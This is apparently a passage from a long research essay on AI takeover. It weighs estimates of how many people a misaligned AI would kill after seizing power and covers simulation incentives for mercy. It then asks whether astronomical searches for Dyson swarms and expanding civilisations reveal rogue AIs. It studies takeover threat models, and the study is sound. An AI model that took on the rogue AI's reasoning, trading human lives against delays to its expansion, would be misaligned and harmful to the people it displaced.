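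Simulations could provide a more concrete incentive. A civilisation that kept control of its own AI could simulate worlds in which an AI has apparently just defeated its makers, then give real resources to the simulated AIs that spare them. A rogue AI that had really won might be unable to rule out that it was in one of these simulations. Let $s$ be the chance that it is, $r$ the reward for mercy, and $c$ what it gives up by being merciful if its world is real. It should spare its makers when

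$$s\,r > (1-s)\,c$$

If $c$ is a billionth of the AI's resources and $s$ is one in a thousand, a reward of about a millionth would be enough. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI* traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. A participant in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that it works even on an AI that considers only what its actions cause. Cooperation between the twins requires a less conventional decision theory, since neither twin's choice causes the other's.

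Soares says that evidential cooperation has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely, and he wrote an essay arguing that decision theory won't rescue us. I think the simulation argument is a weak reason for confidence, because it depends on strangers choosing this use for their resources over all others, and on nobody offering simulated AIs a larger reward for doing something else. Relying on it as a safety plan would be reckless, but even a small chance that it works could affect an AI that would lose almost nothing by sparing a species.

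### Greenblatt's numbers

Ryan Greenblatt tried to combine these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

The definitions affect the totals. A takeover means AIs seize effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs mostly honour. Death includes changing someone's personality beyond recognition without their informed consent. Extinction means every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. An upload, a digital copy of someone's mind running on a computer, counts as a survivor if the person agreed to it or would approve of it on reflection.

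Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The largest is industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. Like Christiano, he thinks keeping people alive would delay the expansion very little, probably by less than a month. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to do this, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough:

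$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

So there is roughly a 70% chance that the AIs have a small motive to spare humans and act on it. They might not act on it because they are too impatient to wait a month, because they are racing each other and can't agree to slow down, or because they never get round to such a minor task. Greenblatt also sees about a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, to which the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources. That possibility and the chance that the AIs don't want rapid expansion slightly raise humanity's odds of survival. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

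The second cause is the takeover itself. AIs might kill people to win, or to hold on to power while people could still threaten them. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. A weak motive to spare people would do little to prevent these deaths, because the AIs would have much more at stake than a month's delay.

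The third cause is an active wish to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to killing them. It could arise because humans feature heavily in an AI's training. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific to people now alive, so he puts the chance of extinction from this cause at only 4%.

The three causes give an extinction risk of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the average death toll to about half of all people.

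Survivors' lives could still be grim. An AI with only a small motive to spare people might move them into shelters and then boil the oceans. Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to perhaps 35%, and of something like extinction to perhaps 25%.

### The wrong kind of care

Yudkowsky accepts that sparing people would take little energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would keep everyone alive. That is less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. He used the billionaire's $77 to argue that needing so little doesn't help us unless the AI wants to spare us. In the *Transcript* of a question session with the podcast Bankless, he agrees that a tiny amount of care would be enough, but says it is about as hard to build as complete care.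 He compares it to a computer that usually runs an old operating system but occasionally runs Windows 11, which still requires someone to write all of Windows 11.

This is a strong argument if engineers have to put the care there on purpose. But nobody designed evolution to make humans kind to powerless strangers, and most of us are a little kind to them anyway. Yudkowsky attributes this to a long list of accidents in human history, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours. As Christiano summarises the view in "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", evolved aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice, and machines trained as ours are would have almost none. Christiano replies that if so many separate accidents each made humans kinder, other minds have probably had similar accidents. I find this a persuasive objection to being nearly certain that other minds would be unkind, though one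 example of a kind species is very little evidence.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI came to care slightly about humans, that care would probably go wrong. They suspect that picking up values from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure, and that an AI would lose any such values as it rewrote itself. If a value did survive, the AI's other preferences would distort it. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI that liked humans might similarly want to change humans. It might grant everyone's wishes, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might also decide that all animals count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

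Soares says elsewhere that an AI is moderately likely to care about something *like* humans, but he doesn't count building an improved substitute as sparing us. In the discussion under "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", one participant expects an AI that thought hard about its values to stop favouring existing minds over better ones it could create. Christiano replies that this is a claim about how reflection affects kindness, and he doubts that humans would lose 99% of theirs if they had longer to think. Another participant would spend a large part of their resources to end factory farming but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens.

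The danger of well-meant changes seems greater for the creators than for a distant species. The creators live in the middle of the AI's industry, so it would have to decide where to put them and how to feed them, and it could get their wishes wrong with each decision. A distant species already has a planet that suits it, so an AI that wasn't sure what the species wanted could leave it and its star alone.

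Even a fairly kind AI might not preserve humanity as it is now. "Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades" predicts that most biological humans would die or die out within about 10 to 80 years of a gradual transition to somewhat nice superintelligence. Some might become uploads without clearly consenting. A comment on "Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline" calls the balance behind that post's prediction very fragile, because we would go extinct if AIs valued us slightly less and they would share power with us if they valued us slightly more.

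### A share of its wealth or a fixed price

Whether the creators live could depend on what "small" means. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as giving up eight million stars. The commenter thinks an AI like this would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

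This AI would wait at most 20 minutes to save everyone. By Ord's range for the number of stars within reach, a month's delay would lose it at least 17 billion stars, about 2,000 times as many as it would give up.

Greenblatt considers a different motive, which would lead an AI to devote a fixed *share* of its resources, however large, to sparing a species. He argues that this is a natural way to care, since even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. But an AI that would give up only a fixed amount of resources to spare its creators becomes more dangerous to them as the universe within its reach gets larger.

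The same calculation gives the AI a much stronger reason to spare a distant species. Sparing its creators would delay the whole expansion, because they live where it begins, while sparing a species it meets later would mean giving up one star and perhaps posting a guard. If the AI in the example valued eight billion aliens as much as eight billion humans, it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them, so it would let them keep their own. An AI could therefore care too little to spare its creators but enough to spare every other species it met, as long as its concern wasn't limited to humans.

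### Few deaths or no survivors

John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt in 2026, expects an outcome closer to all or nothing. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back desperately and either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. Societies also tend to hold together until their defences fail, and then deaths rise sharply. In an epidemic, for example, hospitals keep most patients alive until there are too many to treat.

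Levin compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts kills some passengers but not others. He puts the chance of extinction, or of a few survivors in something like a zoo, at 29%. He sees an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

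These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average. That fits his other numbers if the 29% and the 8% are the takeover futures and about half of all people die in the 8%. The chance of extinction or near-extinction given a takeover would then be 29 in 37, or about 78%, roughly three times Greenblatt's estimate for extinction alone.

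Levin's best point is the one about resistance, because Greenblatt's largest category assumes that people can't do much to disrupt the AIs' industry. The airliner comparison is weaker because, unlike a crash, an AI that wanted some people alive could stop halfway. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would be so calculating. Today's systems often defy people because they have become confused or slipped into a malicious persona, and a superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

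### From the creators' deaths to a distant species

Greenblatt's estimates cover all takeovers, but the AI in this scenario has destroyed its creators, which is evidence about its motives. Our own calculation below divides the estimate for each of the three causes of extinction by their total, 24 percentage points, to find what share of extinctions each would account for.

| Cause of the creators' extinction | Percentage points | Share of extinctions | Would the motive carry over to a distant species? |
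|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by AIs that don't care enough | 15 | 62.5% | Mostly yes |
| The takeover itself | 5 | 20.8% | No, unless the species became a threat |
| An active wish to kill people | 4 | 16.7% | Probably not, if the wish is about humans |

About five-eighths of the cases therefore come from indifference that could extend to a distant species, and about a fifth come from a conflict at home that ended when the creators died. The 5 points apply only if expansion hasn't already caused extinction, so strictly they should be about 4.3, but this correction changes the shares by less than 3 percentage points.

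The five-eighths is probably too high, because it includes AIs that had a small motive to spare humans but not a strong enough one. On Greenblatt's figures, about 15% of AIs that take over have no such motive. The other 85% have one, but it fails in roughly 15% of cases once he allows for stronger motives, so about 13% of AIs that take over have a motive that fails. If both groups are equally likely to cause extinction, complete indifference accounts for about 8 of the 15 points, or a third of all extinctions. It accounts for nearly all 15 if AIs with no motive always cause extinction and those whose motive fails almost never do.

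Learning that an AI has destroyed its creators should then raise the probability of complete indifference from 15% to between 33% and 63%. AIs that had a small motive to spare their creators but destroyed them anyway are harder to classify. If an AI did so because it was too impatient to wait a month, it might never send a probe to another star. But if it was racing its rivals, it might have plenty of time after winning to spare a distant species.

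Other people's views lead to very different shares. Christiano ranks complete indifference below each of three other causes, so on his view it can't account for more than a quarter of extinctions. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly every such AI would be indifferent, in which case we would learn almost nothing new from the creators' deaths. If Greenblatt's later figure of 25% replaces the 15 points for expansion, expansion's share rises to about 74%. Levin's account would move some cases out of expansion, because an indifferent expansion would become a war if people resisted.

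The second and third rows of the table also have exceptions. An AI that killed its creators out of fear might do the same to any species that started building a superintelligence. An AI that hated humans might turn out to hate every mind it didn't control.

A motive to spare others would also have to last until the AI met them, perhaps after thousands of generations of copying. Competition between copies wouldn't necessarily remove it. If one star in a million has a species worth sparing, copies that leave those stars alone grow by only about a millionth less in each generation than copies that take everything. After 10,000 generations, they would be only 1% behind. But the motive doesn't help a copy spread either, so if a copying error deleted it, competition wouldn't bring it back.

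## What does the absence of visible machine expansion tell us?

The case for thinking that a rogue AI would spread to other stars rests on argument rather than observation, but astronomy offers some indirect evidence. If other species had built AIs that destroyed them and spread, the results might be visible from Earth, and astronomers have found none. Some writers conclude that AI kills civilisations before they can spread. Others conclude that AIs which kill their makers and then spread must be very rare.

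### AI as the Great Filter

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI usually ends a civilisation within 100 to 200 years. AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on data and computing power, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and a hostile environment. A species will therefore probably build a superintelligence before it has a self-sustaining colony on a second planet, when one disaster can still destroy it. Rival groups might put AI in charge of their weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance and release a lethal virus.

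Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which De Visscher used to estimate how common alien AIs are. Garrett takes the astronomical factors together as about 0.1 a year, and the chances of life, intelligence and technology together as another 0.1, which leaves

$$N \approx 0.01\,L$$

If civilisations that use radio have a lifetime $L$ of 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains only one or two of them at a time, so it is not surprising that radio searches have missed them.

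This argument depends less on AI than it seems to. Garrett calls the second 0.1 optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If that value were one in a million, even civilisations that lasted 100,000 years would almost never overlap, and the galaxy would be quiet whether or not AI destroyed any of them.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) raises a more serious difficulty. The lifespan of 100 to 200 years applies to the biological species, and searches should also detect whatever replaced it. Garrett's figures imply that a new technological civilisation appears in the Milky Way every century on average, or about 50 million in the last five billion years. If AI destroyed most of them, tens of millions of AIs had the chance to spread through the galaxy, and apparently none did.

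Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space travel, and treats the lack of galaxy-spanning civilisations as further evidence for a filter. This lack is evidence for his filter only if the machines usually perish too. A nuclear war could destroy both the machines and their makers, but a virus released by a superintelligence need not harm the superintelligence itself. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, call the implications of Garrett's proposal "less clear-cut" than the danger to humanity, because the idea that such an AI would also threaten itself is more speculative. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds that a filter can't explain the silence if it destroys a species after it has launched self-replicating probes, because the probes carry on without their makers.

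### Two dangers that exclude each other

An AI that kills its makers and then visibly fills space has still passed the Great Filter. So if an AI from Earth is going to take over the reachable universe, we must already have passed every very improbable step toward that outcome.

The absence of visible machine expansion could be explained without AI having killed anyone. In an illustration of Hanson's, a star system has to pass eleven steps, each with a 1% chance: nine biological steps, having a suitable star and planet, and avoiding self-destruction. The chance of passing all eleven is $10^{-22}$, and the observable universe has about $10^{22}$ stars, so we should expect about one success.

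Conversely, any evidence of a filter ahead of us counts against an AI from Earth spreading. Bostrom hopes that Mars turns out to be sterile, because life that began there independently would suggest that the early steps are easy and the hard one is still to come. Finding such life should make people less worried that a rogue AI from Earth will overrun the galaxy, but not less worried that one will kill them, because an AI that destroyed its makers but did not outlast them could itself be the filter.

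A filter ahead of us and an unfriendly AI are anti-correlated risks, so the more likely one is, the less likely the other is. Miller (2018) therefore argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that humanity should possibly be more hopeful if it has convincing evidence for both dangers than if it has convincing evidence for only one.

A simple case shows how that could happen. Suppose our methods of judging danger are either accurate, raising the alarm only about real dangers, or alarmist, raising it about everything. A single alarm would have to come from accurate methods, and we would be in serious trouble. Two alarms about dangers that exclude each other would show that our methods were alarmist, and we would return to whatever we believed before hearing them. But this conclusion depends on the AI expanding. If an AI could kill its makers and then stop, the two alarms might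 be about the same event.

### How many AIs could all stay out of sight?

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that the absence of visible machine expansion is reassuring. If AIs elsewhere had taken over their planets and kept growing, some stars should have suddenly dimmed, brightened or vanished. Since none seem to have, the post concludes that either humanity is unique or growth usually peters out before it becomes visible from far away. One reply objects that we also see no civilisations that kept control of their AIs and spread. The absence is therefore evidence against visible expansion of every kind, and can't show that AI takeovers in particular are rare.

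A rogue AI could have existed without anyone on Earth noticing if it died with its makers, stayed at home or hid. It might plausibly have died with them if it started a war before it could run the power stations itself, though such an AI would fall outside the scenario here. It might have stayed at home because its goal was modest or because it feared that its copies would rebel. It might have hidden by expanding quietly, as Ivliev describes, or by using deadly probes like Brin's, which Wilman and colleagues consider consistent with all the evidence.

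Suppose that, for one reason or another, a rogue AI has a 27% chance of never becoming visible. The figure is only an illustration. If $n$ rogue AIs have arisen and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them stay out of sight is

$$0.27^{\,n}$$

If the probability is 27% for each AI independently, the probability for all of them together is about 7% for two AIs, 0.14% for five, and two in a million for ten. For the tens of millions that Garrett's figures imply, it is effectively zero, and it would still be if the 27% were raised to 99.99%.

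A shared cause would change the result, as in the earlier calculation of whether at least one AI would expand. For example, if no machine can run unattended for the thousands of years a voyage takes, none of the $n$ AIs would be visible, however large $n$ is.

Kipping reports a standard objection to explanations of this type, which is that they commit the "monocultural fallacy" of assuming every civilisation in the universe makes the same choice. The objection is fair when the explanation relies on a shared preference, such as a distaste for empire. It is much weaker when the explanation relies on a physical limit, such as how long machines can last, because that limit would apply to every civilisation.

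### Looking for waste heat

The absence of visible machine expansion means little unless astronomers have searched for it properly. The best method is to look for waste heat, which an AI's machines would inevitably give off. A Dyson swarm at about room temperature would glow most brightly in infrared light, at a wavelength of about ten micrometres. On the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use, a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of a star and a Type III civilisation uses that of a galaxy.

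The largest searches use the WISE space telescope, which mapped the whole sky in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) showed how to convert a galaxy's infrared brightness into an upper limit on the energy that any civilisations there could be using, and concluded that Type III civilisations are very rare in the nearby universe. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) examined the reddest sources among the roughly 100,000 galaxies that appear as more than points of light in WISE images.

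Dust limits what such a search can rule out. It absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared, much as a swarm would, so a dusty galaxy full of newborn stars can look like one where a swarm is capturing starlight. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026), the 2015 limits apply only to civilisations that capture at least 50 to 80% of their galaxy's starlight. An AI capturing the light of a tenth of the stars in one of those galaxies would have gone unnoticed.

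A later search by the astronomer Brian Lacki covered about three million galaxies, including ones like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light years, and also found nothing. Lacki concluded that Type III civilisations effectively don't exist in the observable universe. But this search could detect only galaxies that someone had completely enclosed and that gave off their heat at very low temperatures.

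*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses a handy rule to turn a null result into a number. If a fraction $f$ of galaxies had a detectable civilisation, the chance of finding none among $N$ galaxies would be $(1-f)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$f \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Finding none among 100,000 galaxies would therefore mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 has one.

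This rule treats each galaxy as an independent sample, which works for civilisations that stay in their own galaxies. An AI that spread between galaxies would occupy whole groups of neighbouring ones, so 100,000 galaxies close to us might amount to only a few independent samples. The searches therefore mainly show that no such AI has taken over our part of the universe, and they provide little evidence about how many have started farther away.

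An AI might also run its machines cold, since computing can take less energy at low temperatures. *Slysh haloes* (2026) examines structures only slightly warmer than the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. They would give off heat at wavelengths of a fraction of a millimetre, which the infrared searches don't cover, although some existing telescope observations could reveal it.

Colder machinery needs more surface to shed the same heat, because a surface gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. A sphere at 300 kelvin would need a radius about 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun to shed the Sun's whole output. At 10 kelvin, the radius would be about 1,500 times Earth's distance, and the area 810,000 times as large. An AI short of building material would therefore probably run its machinery warm.

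### Seven candidates and their neighbours

Searches of individual stars could find an AI that had harvested its own sun's energy and gone no farther. In the best-known search, *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined the catalogues of WISE and two other surveys for about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. They looked for stars that appeared normal in visible light but too bright in the infrared, as a star with a partial Dyson swarm would. Seven stars passed every test, all of them small red stars called M dwarfs. Their extra infrared was 7 to 17% of their total light.

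The candidates soon began to look like chance alignments with distant galaxies. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) found radio sources close to three of the seven, labelled A, B and G. M dwarfs seldom emit steady radio waves, but distant galaxies with active black holes often do, and some of these galaxies are so dusty that they emit almost all their light in the infrared. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so infrared light that seemed to come from a star could easily have come from a galaxy far behind it.

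Sharper radio images confirmed that G's companion is a galaxy of this kind. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at D and E, neither of which had a radio source. They found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star that accounted for the extra infrared.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, examined older images of the other candidates, including three later additions, H, I and J. They found strong signs of a background source for B and C, suggestive signs for A, and ambiguous signs for H and J. Only candidates F and I showed no clear sign of one. This is weak support for a Dyson swarm, because the same method had found nothing clearly wrong with D or E.

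Suazo and colleagues had judged this risk small. They estimated that about 12 in a million stars lie in front of such a galaxy, which gives two or three cases among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But some of those stars may have been detected at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. The same rate applied to all five million stars gives 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, since many of these galaxies would have failed the survey's other tests, but there were clearly enough to produce a handful of false candidates.

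The survey covered only about one in 20,000 of the Milky Way's stars, but that is enough to cast doubt on Garrett's optimistic figures. If 50 million AIs had arisen among 100 billion stars, and each had left a lasting swarm around its home star, the five million stars surveyed would include about 2,500 swarms. Suazo and colleagues found seven candidates, most of which are no longer considered candidates. The search would have missed complete swarms, which hide the star, and very cold ones. Still, either civilisations appear far less often than Garrett supposes, or nearly all of their AIs leave no large structures behind.

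### Who is left to look?

Even a perfect telescope would give a biased picture, because an expanding AI can remove the people who would have seen it. An observer can see one coming only between the arrival of its light and the arrival of its probes. If the AI starts $d$ light years away and its probes travel at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light, that interval lasts

$$d\left(\frac{1}{v}-1\right)\ \text{years}$$

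At any moment, the AI's light has filled a sphere around its home, and its probes have filled a smaller sphere inside it. The probes have therefore overrun a share $v^3$ of all the places from which anyone could have seen the AI. Suppose expanders are common enough that the light of three, on average, would have reached a typical place by now. The chance that a place the probes haven't yet reached sees none of them is

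$$e^{-3(1-v^3)}$$

The table leaves out the expansion of space and assumes that the AI changes the look of each region as soon as it arrives.

| Speed of probes (share of light speed) | Warning from one billion light years away | Share of places in view of the AI that it hasn't reached | Chance that a surviving observer sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 billion years | 99.9% | 5% |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 87.5% | 7% |
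| 99% | 10 million years | 3% | 91% |

Seeing no machine expansion is therefore good evidence against slow expanders but poor evidence against very fast ones, because the fast ones would already have overrun most of the worlds their light has reached. Inside our own galaxy, the warning is short at almost any plausible speed. If an AI 50,000 light years away sent out probes at half the speed of light, we could see it for only 50,000 years before they arrived. The evidence that nobody has overrun the Milky Way comes mostly from the fact that we exist.

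People disagree about whether that can be used as evidence. At 99% of the speed of light, only about one place in 20 in this example would still be untouched, so our survival seems surprising. But no observers would be left in the other 19. Kipping explains that under the self-sampling assumption, where we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, we can infer very little from our existence alone about how much of the universe machines have filled.

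A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to theories on which there are more observers like us. In Kipping's model, a higher rate $\lambda$ of expanders goes with more civilisations but leaves less room for them, so the number of observers is proportional to

$$\lambda\,e^{-k\lambda}$$

where $k$ depends on the speed of the probes and the time they have had. The number is greatest when expanders have filled about 63% of the universe. Kipping takes this as tacit support for the idea that expanders exist.

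The support depends on the model's assumption that expanders and civilisations become more common together. If civilisations could be common while hardly any produced an expander, there would be even more observers, so the same principle would favour that scenario. It would then favour a filter ahead of us, making it less likely that an AI from Earth will ever spread. Kipping acknowledges that there is no settled theory of this kind of reasoning, so conclusions that depend on choosing one principle over the other deserve little confidence.

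### Grabby aliens

Hanson and colleagues built the selection effect into a model of the whole universe in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Quiet aliens are hard to see, while loud ones expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Hanson and colleagues call the loud aliens in their model "grabby", and the mathematics is the same whether these are a species or the AI that killed it.

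The model offers an explanation for why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If life has to pass $n$ very improbable steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so by time $t$ grows as $t^n$. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival, because once they have filled the universe, no new species can arise in empty space. Any species that sees an empty sky therefore has to be early.

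The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each to within about a factor of four:

- *The power $n$.* They take this from the number of hard steps that seem to have occurred in Earth's history.
- *The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.* They set this by assuming that humanity's date is a typical one for such a civilisation to begin.
- *The speed of expansion.* They infer that it is high, because slower expanders would have left large, visible regions in our sky.

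"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud, or "grabby", civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, already control 40 to 50% of the universe. It estimates that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. We should expect another quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations turn grabby. So if rogue AIs often spread, they would seldom find anyone nearby to destroy.

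*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* objects that the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours, has more than a trillion stars, many as old as the Sun. An expander that began almost anywhere in it would have reached us by now. This is a good argument against expanders being common, but they are rare in the model. If at most one arises per 100,000 galaxies, a group of about a hundred galaxies, most of them tiny, would have at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one.

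Other objections challenge more basic assumptions. Kipping cites 2025 work by Mills and colleagues that challenges the idea that evolution had to pass a few extremely improbable steps. Without those steps, the chance of advanced life rises much less sharply with time, and humanity looks less early. Ivliev disputes the assumption that expansion would be visible. If it wouldn't be, our failure to see any doesn't show that expanders must be fast.

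Olson's model of many expanders and Kipping's simpler one don't need the hard steps, but they produce a universe that is about half full only if the rate at which expanders appear falls within a narrow range. In Kipping's model, making expanders ten times as common would turn a half-full universe into one that is more than 99.9% full.

### How often they arise and how one would behave

The number of rogue AIs that spread visibly is the number that have arisen multiplied by the share that spread visibly. An empty sky shows that this product is small, but not whether few rogue AIs have arisen or few of them spread visibly. The difference is important for predicting what an AI from Earth would do.

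Suppose it is equally likely that no rogue AIs or exactly ten have arisen where we could have seen them spread. Suppose also a 10% chance that some shared cause keeps every rogue AI out of sight, and that otherwise each has the 27% chance from before of staying out of sight. Before anyone looks at the sky, the chance that the next rogue AI would spread visibly is $0.9 \times 0.73$, or about 66%.

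Astronomers then look and find nothing, which all but rules out ten independent AIs. There is now about a 91% chance that none has arisen, and a 9% chance that ten arose and a shared cause kept them all out of sight. The chance that the next one would spread falls only to about 60%. Finding nothing has changed our beliefs about how many AIs there have been far more than our beliefs about how one behaves.

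For someone who began 90% sure that ten rogue AIs had arisen, the chance that the next one would spread falls much further, from 66% to about 35%, because a shared cause has become a serious possibility. Both falls are smaller if expanders travel at close to the speed of light and our survival doesn't count as evidence.

The silence is therefore a real reason to doubt that rogue AIs expand if technological species are common, but we can learn almost nothing from it if we are probably alone. Better evidence about how easily life begins, from Mars or from the atmospheres of planets around other stars, could help settle which is true.
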